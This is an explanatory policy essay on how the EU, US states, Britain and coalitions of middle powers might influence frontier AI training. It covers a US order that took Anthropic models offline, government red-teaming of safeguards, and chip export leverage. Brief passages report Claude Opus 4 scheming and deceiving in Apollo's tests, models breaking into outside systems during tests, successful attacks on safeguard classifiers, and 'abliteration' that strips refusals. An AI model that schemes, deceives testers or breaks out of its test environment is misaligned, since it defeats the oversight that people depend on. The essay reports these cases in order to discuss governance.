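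The delay gives some support to sceptics who argue that Brussels gives way when industry pushes. But legislators could also have postponed the general-purpose rules when they amended the Act, and those rules became enforceable on the original date.

### The American order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model, on 9 June 2026. The more capable Claude Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners. On 10 June a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated Fable 5's safety controls. Two days later the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) reports that the order cited national security. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

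Late that Friday, Anthropic switched both models off for everybody rather than trying to cut off only foreigners. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, explains that many customers share the same cloud service, which made it impractical to enforce a nationality rule on only some of them. Geofencing wouldn't have helped, because an internet address shows roughly where a user is, not their nationality. Read literally, the order covered a Canadian engineer in San Francisco but not an American student in Berlin.

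In terms of the decision formula, separate treatment was so expensive that the company applied the rule to all its customers. The Brussels Effect works the same way, but this happened much faster and with an American rule, and it left American customers without the models too. The order didn't change how Anthropic had trained either model, but it took the company's best models off the market worldwide the same day, which no European regulator has done to a frontier developer.

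The June order was, by several accounts, the first export control on particular AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May before companies had to comply. The June order went further in one respect, by covering people who only sent questions to a model on American servers.

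Anthropic called the order disproportionate. Europe reacted with alarm, and Euronews used the phrase "wake-up call" in its headline the next day, *'Wake-up call'* (2026). The shutdown was temporary, and the bar on foreigners had been lifted for at least some Europeans by 10 September, when Euronews reported in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) that ENISA could use Mythos 5.

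ENISA waited three months longer than Anthropic's selected partners for access to Mythos. The order accounts for some of the wait, but Anthropic also chooses its partners, and outsiders cannot easily separate the two causes. The delay mattered because Mythos is unusually good at finding security flaws, so a defender with access can repair weaknesses that an attacker with a similar model would exploit.

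The AI Act's new powers don't give ENISA a right to access models like Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission can demand access to evaluate a model, check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, but not to help European agencies protect hospitals and power grids. The EU got access to Mythos because Anthropic had offered it to ENISA, even before the Commission's powers took effect.

### Tariffs, visas and letters to companies

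The June order wasn't aimed at European regulation. Other American measures have been, and several official statements from 2025 show how the pressure works.

| Date | Who acted | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | President Trump | Signed a memorandum against foreign fines and taxes on American companies, which also told officials to examine whether EU or British rules push those companies to develop or use technology in ways that undermine free speech |
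| 28 May 2025 | State Department | Announced visa restrictions on foreigners it holds responsible for censoring Americans, and objected to officials who demand worldwide content moderation |
| 21 August 2025 | White House and European Commission | Issued a joint statement on trade that committed both to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" |
| 21 August 2025 | Federal Trade Commission | Wrote to more than a dozen technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or censoring them to satisfy foreign laws might break American consumer law |
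| 16 December 2025 | US Trade Representative | Threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming SAP, Spotify and Mistral among others |
| 23 December 2025 | State Department | Barred five Europeans from the country, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the DSA |

The other four included the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that estimated how many child abuse images Grok had produced. The visa bans came less than three weeks after the Commission fined X.

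Most of these measures concern the DSA, the DMA and digital taxes, not the AI Act, but two bear directly on whether European rules spread. The State Department objected to foreign officials asking for worldwide changes, and the Federal Trade Commission warned companies against making such changes voluntarily for the simplicity of a single policy. Both measures raise the cost of following a European rule everywhere, which, under the decision formula, pushes companies to follow it only in Europe.

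American pushback would affect some rules more than others. Running an extra safety test can hardly harm Americans, and California requires similar procedures anyway. Leaving certain websites out of a training run would also be hard to call censorship, though a determined government might try. The most exposed rules are those on what models say, which were already the cheapest for companies to follow only in Europe.

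The economic case for the pressure comes partly from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives funding from the technology industry. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* argues that European rules take money and engineers from American AI companies while Chinese rivals face no comparable burden at home. It reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the DMA, that American companies have paid 83% of all GDPR fines although they supply only 10% of the EU's imports of information technology services, and that the EU took $6.7 billion from American technology companies in 2024.

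The hours are a real burden, although Meta spent them on its platforms, not on training models. The comparison of fines with imports is weak because GDPR fines depend on how a company handles personal data, and American companies hold far more of Europeans' data than a 10% share of imports suggests. China also regulates its own developers, for instance by requiring security reviews of public chatbots.

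ITIF's stronger argument, though not the one it stresses, is that European regulators can press hardest on companies with European customers, offices and revenue, so a law that formally applies to everyone will in practice fall mostly on American companies. DeepSeek's experience in Italy and the lack of training-data summaries from Chinese developers are consistent with this.

### What this does to the bargain

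A government without frontier training capacity can bargain with developers over access to its market. This works only while the developer wants to sell there and the developer's own government allows it. In June, Anthropic wanted to sell Fable 5 to Europeans, but a US government order prevented it. While the order stood, a European threat to exclude the model would have had no effect, because the model was already unavailable there.

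American export controls could also stop the Commission from using its powers. If the Commission opened an evaluation and asked for the weights of a company's strongest model, as its regulation allows, the US government could forbid the company to give them to foreign officials, on the same grounds it gave in June. The company would then have to break either American or European law, and because its headquarters, staff and chips are in the United States, it would almost certainly break the European one. Had the June order still applied, it would have barred the Commission's own evaluators, since they are also foreign nationals.

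Some people conclude that Europe is too dependent to enforce its rules, partly because of pressure from Washington and partly because enforcement could hurt Europe itself. If the Commission had a dangerous model withdrawn from the EU, attackers elsewhere could go on using it while European defenders couldn't, and firms that had built products on it would have to find another supplier. The EU would be imposing on itself much of the harm that the June order did. The EU has ways to retaliate against the United States, including a 2023 law against economic coercion that allows it to restrict foreign services, but using that law against American AI would cut off the services Europe is afraid of losing. A Commission that expects tariffs in reply to a fine, and knows its companies have few alternatives, may well settle for a promise of better documentation.

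Others expect companies with large European revenue to comply whatever Washington says, and the record so far mostly supports them. OpenAI and Anthropic sent the AI Office documents before it could force them to, and both have replied to its formal requests. Uuk noted in October that the two companies were preparing to list on the stock market. Anthropic has since done so, and a listed company must disclose serious legal risks to investors, so an open investigation is unwelcome even if it never leads to a fine. Cutting off foreign customers also hurts the United States, because American companies lose the sales.

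But the evidence for this second view comes entirely from requests that are easy to meet. Answering questions about an incident takes up some of a developer's lawyers' time, and the US government hasn't publicly objected to developers doing it. Nobody has yet asked a frontier developer to hand over weights, withdraw a model or retrain one. The dependence argument looks stronger for those demands, and it is strongest for the most capable models, since the US government cares most about who can use them. Europe probably still has good leverage over disclosure and safety procedures, and over rules that a developer can easily build into its next model.

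US pushback may ease somewhat. In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, and EU officials hope this will make Washington easier to deal with. But the order to Anthropic came from the executive branch, which doesn't change hands before January 2029.

The expected proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic may not settle the argument. If they end in binding commitments to contain models better during tests, some will say that the Commission settled for what the companies had already done, and others that the companies gave way. The test would be a case in which a developer was willing to meet a demand but its government told it to refuse.

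## Influence by other means: copied laws, government testing and joint action

A government that can't rely on its market to influence developers has other options. It can write rules that a government with more direct power over developers may copy. It can offer to test models, a service developers may find useful. Or it can act with other governments, including those of countries that supply the machines and chips that training depends on.

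### California, New York and Illinois

The de jure Brussels Effect, in which other governments copy EU rules, would matter most if California did the copying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there, so the state can sue them in local courts, and they can't escape its law by turning away Californian customers. The largest training sites are in other states, but many of the people who decide what goes into a training run work around San Francisco.

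California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers many of the same topics as the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice.

| Subject | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26, with most duties only for developers earning over $500m a year |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office, with a public summary where needed | Company publishes it and may redact parts |
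| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes by an unsupervised model, loss of control |
| Going on after a bad test | Only if the company judges the risk acceptable, including during development | Company explains how it decides |
| New models | Full report to the AI Office | Public report summarising the risk assessment |
| Outside evaluators | Compulsory, with exceptions | Company states how far it used them |
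| Incidents | Report within two to fifteen days | Report within fifteen days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Internal use | Little beyond the framework and incident reports | Confidential summary to the state every three months |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover | $1m per violation |

The Code comes closest to regulating training in requiring signatories to stop developing a model if they judge its risks unacceptable. SB 53 is weaker here, because it only requires companies to explain how their assessments affect their decisions to release a model or use it extensively in-house. SB 53 also has no rules on training data, although another California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data since January 2026.

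But California can fine a company for breaking its own published framework. OpenAI uses one framework for both California and the EU, so California's attorney general could arguably enforce a promise that OpenAI originally wrote for the EU.

The history of SB 53 suggests that it was not copied from the Code, although the Code appeared less than three months before Newsom signed the bill. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. SB 1047 took its threshold of 10^26 operations from an American executive order of 2023. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, the day before the Code's drafters held their opening meeting with the public, so Californians had most of these ideas before the Code existed.

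SB 53's opening findings refer to a working group that Newsom set up after the veto and to the safety frameworks that large developers were already publishing. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would put into law what Anthropic and others already did. The working group's report discussed the AI Act only as one precedent among several.

The best evidence of a European link is a letter OpenAI sent to Governor Newsom in August 2025. The company asked him to treat developers as complying with Californian requirements if they had signed a framework such as the EU Code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already committed to the Code, so it would have qualified without doing anything more. California adopted only a small part of the idea. The state may accept compliance with federal rules, but not European ones, in place of its own incident reports. The letter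 shows that a developer wanted its European commitments to count in California, but not that California borrowed its law from Europe.

SB 53 has produced new documents that apply to a company's models everywhere, so it meets the first and third conditions of the test of influence. No developer is publicly known to have changed its training because of it. SB 53 mostly fails the fourth condition as a route for European influence, because it and the European law both codify what the same few companies were already doing by 2024.

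No leading developer does its main training in New York or Illinois, so both states have the same problem as the EU, with a smaller market. New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer whose filters weren't good enough might have had to retrain the model to sell it there. Before signing the bill that December, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to agree to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

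New York's amended law is close to California's SB 53, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul presented it as building on California's law. New York clearly copied another government's law, but it copied the state where the developers are and gave up its own most demanding rule to do so.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar, but according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The EU Code requires outside evaluation of models, but not a yearly outside audit of the company. As with safety tests, a developer would have little reason to run a separate audit for Illinois. If auditors start comparing companies' training decisions with the companies' own frameworks, a state without frontier training will have changed how developers work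 worldwide. That would change only procedure unless an auditor's findings led to different training.

Federal action could also block all three states' AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them entirely.

### Testing without a statute

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as part of the science ministry, tests models under voluntary agreements with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No British law requires developers to submit their models for testing.

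The company typically gives the institute's staff access to an unreleased model through a private interface, sometimes with its safeguards switched off so they can see what it can do. The staff check how much it helps with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks, then try to get past the safeguards. They report privately to the company, which decides what to do. Companies have reasons to agree, since the institute can draw on secret government knowledge about weapons, the tests are a small burden for a developer, and a company can mention them in its safety report.

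Two developers have described changes they made after government testing. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the institute had been attacking the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes, enforced its policies more strictly, and further trained its classifiers, the smaller models that screen conversations. Anthropic wrote the same month that British and American government testers had attacked early versions of its classifiers. One attack worked so generally that Anthropic restructured its safeguards.

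In both cases the companies changed the safeguards but, as far as outsiders know, not the main model; the training OpenAI did was of the filter. These cases therefore fail the second condition. They do well on the others, because the safeguards protect against misuse by customers in any country and the companies credited the testers. Few changes made in response to legislation have such a clear cause, perhaps because developers lose nothing by crediting a helpful partner.

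Testers are more likely to affect training if they see a model before its developer finishes post-training. In 2025 the London lab Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing that version. Anthropic trained the model further before its release and considered the problem largely fixed. But Anthropic's own staff had found related faults and noticed that they had accidentally left out a set of training examples, so Apollo may not have changed the outcome. Apollo is also a private organisation with no more power than the institute.

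The institute's research may influence pretraining more slowly. In August 2025 researchers from the institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit group, showed that filtering text about biological threats out of a small model's pretraining data made it much harder for others to teach it that material later. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and didn't noticeably harm the model's other abilities. Such filtering is most useful to developers that publish weights. OpenAI had already filtered some dangerous material out of the data for gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released the same month, so the paper can't have prompted that decision. It may have influenced later ones, but no leading developer is known to have credited it.

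The weakness of this arrangement is that the developer controls it. The developer chooses which models to submit and when, and can release one before the tests are done. Google gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in March 2025, *Time* reported that summer. The institute could do nothing about the late access. Sixty British politicians accused Google that summer of breaking its safety commitments. A developer that expects a bad result can also stop taking part.

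Britain doesn't plan to change this soon. Despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, the government intends to seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. He will also make the institute's expertise available to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That could give a government with no testers of its own some knowledge of the models its citizens use, though presumably only as much as the developers allow.

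Better testing is also limited because a tester can tell a developer that a model is dangerous without knowing what training would make it safe. No statute would remove this limit. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

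### Proposals for an international body

Governments made several proposals for joint oversight in the autumn of 2026, after AI models had broken into outside systems during tests that summer. Finland and Norway led the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it. The countries included Germany, Singapore, Kenya and Kazakhstan. The United States and China did not sign, and Britain, France and Japan were not on the list of signatories when Finland published it on 21 September.

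The signatories ask UN members only to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution could affect training considerably, for example by sending inspectors to check how much computing a developer had used or by convening governments while a dangerous model was still in training. They also call for "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but as part of the safety protocols that companies write for themselves, so no outsider would enforce it.

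Canada has proposed a more specific body. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with other G7 ministers in September. The board would evaluate models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the banking crisis. In June, when an American order made Anthropic shut down two models, Carney had argued that depending on a few powerful models was risky, much as the links between large banks had been, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

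The Financial Stability Board can't order banks to do anything, but its members write the standards it agrees into national law. This works tolerably well because its members include the United States, Britain and China, where many of the largest banks are based. The main difficulty with copying it is that a technology board without the United States and China would set standards for companies that almost none of its members could regulate at home. Solomon's board would also have a harder job, because it would evaluate individual models, whereas the Financial Stability Board doesn't inspect individual banks before they open. Solomon's board would depend on developers handing over their models voluntarily, as they do in Britain.

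Support for the board has grown, but it has not been set up. Uuk reports that the civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November asked them to back it. On 3 December, Solomon was still calling for something to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

France got further in one respect, because developers signed its text. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Developers that signed commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use". Covering those stages is unusual, since most European rules apply fully only when a model goes on sale. But the commitment is easy to satisfy, because engineers already stop training runs when hardware fails or results look wrong,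 and the declaration lets each company decide when a danger justifies stopping.

The promise on testing is even weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. They also acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique for editing a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests. Developers of open models could reduce that risk through training, but the declaration includes no commitment to do so.

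Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA considered the text too weak, and that the signatories did not agree on shared limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google and Meta didn't. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion without signing. The Dutch government lists nine supporting countries, including Britain and Japan, while Stanciuc lists six. No company has announced a change to its training as a result, so the declaration fails the first condition for now.

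Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The members include the United States and China, where nearly all frontier training happens. One of the compact's four guardrails is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it goes wrong and step in. Another is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks.

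The Compact may be the most relevant of these proposals to training, because Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself without human direction. A serious version might limit how far developers could let their models design and train their successors. So far Britain has offered principles, and the AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States and China each have a veto.

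The American position makes agreement unlikely in the near term. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI even as Canada and others called for oversight at the UN. Trump has called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax", Uuk reports. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set the rules at the G7 summit in June, but the leaders made no binding decision.

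Developers readily sign general principles. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to ten principles in early December, after King Charles had invited developers and others to talks at Dumfries House in Scotland. Google signed these principles but is not on the Paris list, which suggests that the wording and the company's other interests matter more than any general willingness to cooperate.

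A coalition without the United States could still win changes to a model that its members can't win separately. In the earlier invented example, a market worth $100 million in profit couldn't get the developer to use different pretraining data, because applying the rule everywhere would cost the developer $200 million, more than leaving the market would. If three such markets enforced the same rule together, leaving all three would cost $300 million, and the developer would change the model for everyone.

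BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on a meeting in Ottawa where AI policy specialists discussed this kind of alliance. One participant doubted that a call from Carney alone for a pause in development would have any effect. Members of an alliance would have to agree on the rule and then all refuse the model if a developer ignored it, but each would be tempted to let its own companies keep access. None of the autumn's texts includes a commitment to refuse a model.

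### Machines, chips and what their suppliers could ask

Some countries that train no frontier models supply things that every frontier developer needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory attached to them. Japan supplies other essential equipment and materials.

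In principle, the Dutch government could allow ASML to export a machine only if the chips it made went to developers that met certain safety standards. EU law lets member states restrict exports of goods with both civil and military uses on grounds such as public security. A condition about models that could help someone build weapons might fit those grounds, but one about copyright almost certainly wouldn't.

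The condition would have to pass through a long chain of sales. ASML sells to TSMC, TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Nvidia sells them to a cloud company, and the cloud company rents them to a developer. The same factories also make chips for phones and laptops. Machines already installed keep working for years, so a refusal would affect new capacity first, and a developer might not notice it until well after the training run it was meant to affect. The Dutch government could act faster by restricting maintenance and spare parts, but that would hurt every customer of the factory.

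No supplier country is publicly known to have demanded anything about how developers train models. The Netherlands has never licensed the export of extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machines to China, and since 2023 it has also controlled exports of some older types. Japan has imposed similar controls. Both countries acted under American pressure, and the aim was to limit China's supply of advanced chips, not to make models safer.

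Chip controls have nonetheless changed training in a way that market rules haven't. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on Nvidia H800s, chips with slower connections that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek's engineers described how they adapted the model's design and training software to the slower connections. DeepSeek changed its training because of the rule and published the resulting weights worldwide, which meets all four conditions of the test. But the rule was American, and it affected how efficiently DeepSeek trained, not what the model learned or what safety work DeepSeek did.

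A supplier that used this power for its own ends could also expect retaliation. ASML depends on American technology, including light sources made in San Diego, which gives Washington control over many of its exports. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and within weeks carmakers were warning of shortages. The Dutch suspended their order in November. Nexperia's chips are cheap and fairly ordinary. A dispute over the machines used to make the world's AI chips would cause much larger losses, and the Netherlands would be up against a frontier developer's home government.

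Supplier countries could more easily offer information. To verify how much computing a developer had used, an international body would need to know roughly how many chips existed and who had bought them. TSMC and the memory makers have some of this information, and their governments could require them to share it confidentially. According to the Dutch list of signatories, the Netherlands and Japan both signed the Paris Declaration, which commits them to common evaluation methods and early warning of incidents but doesn't mention chips.
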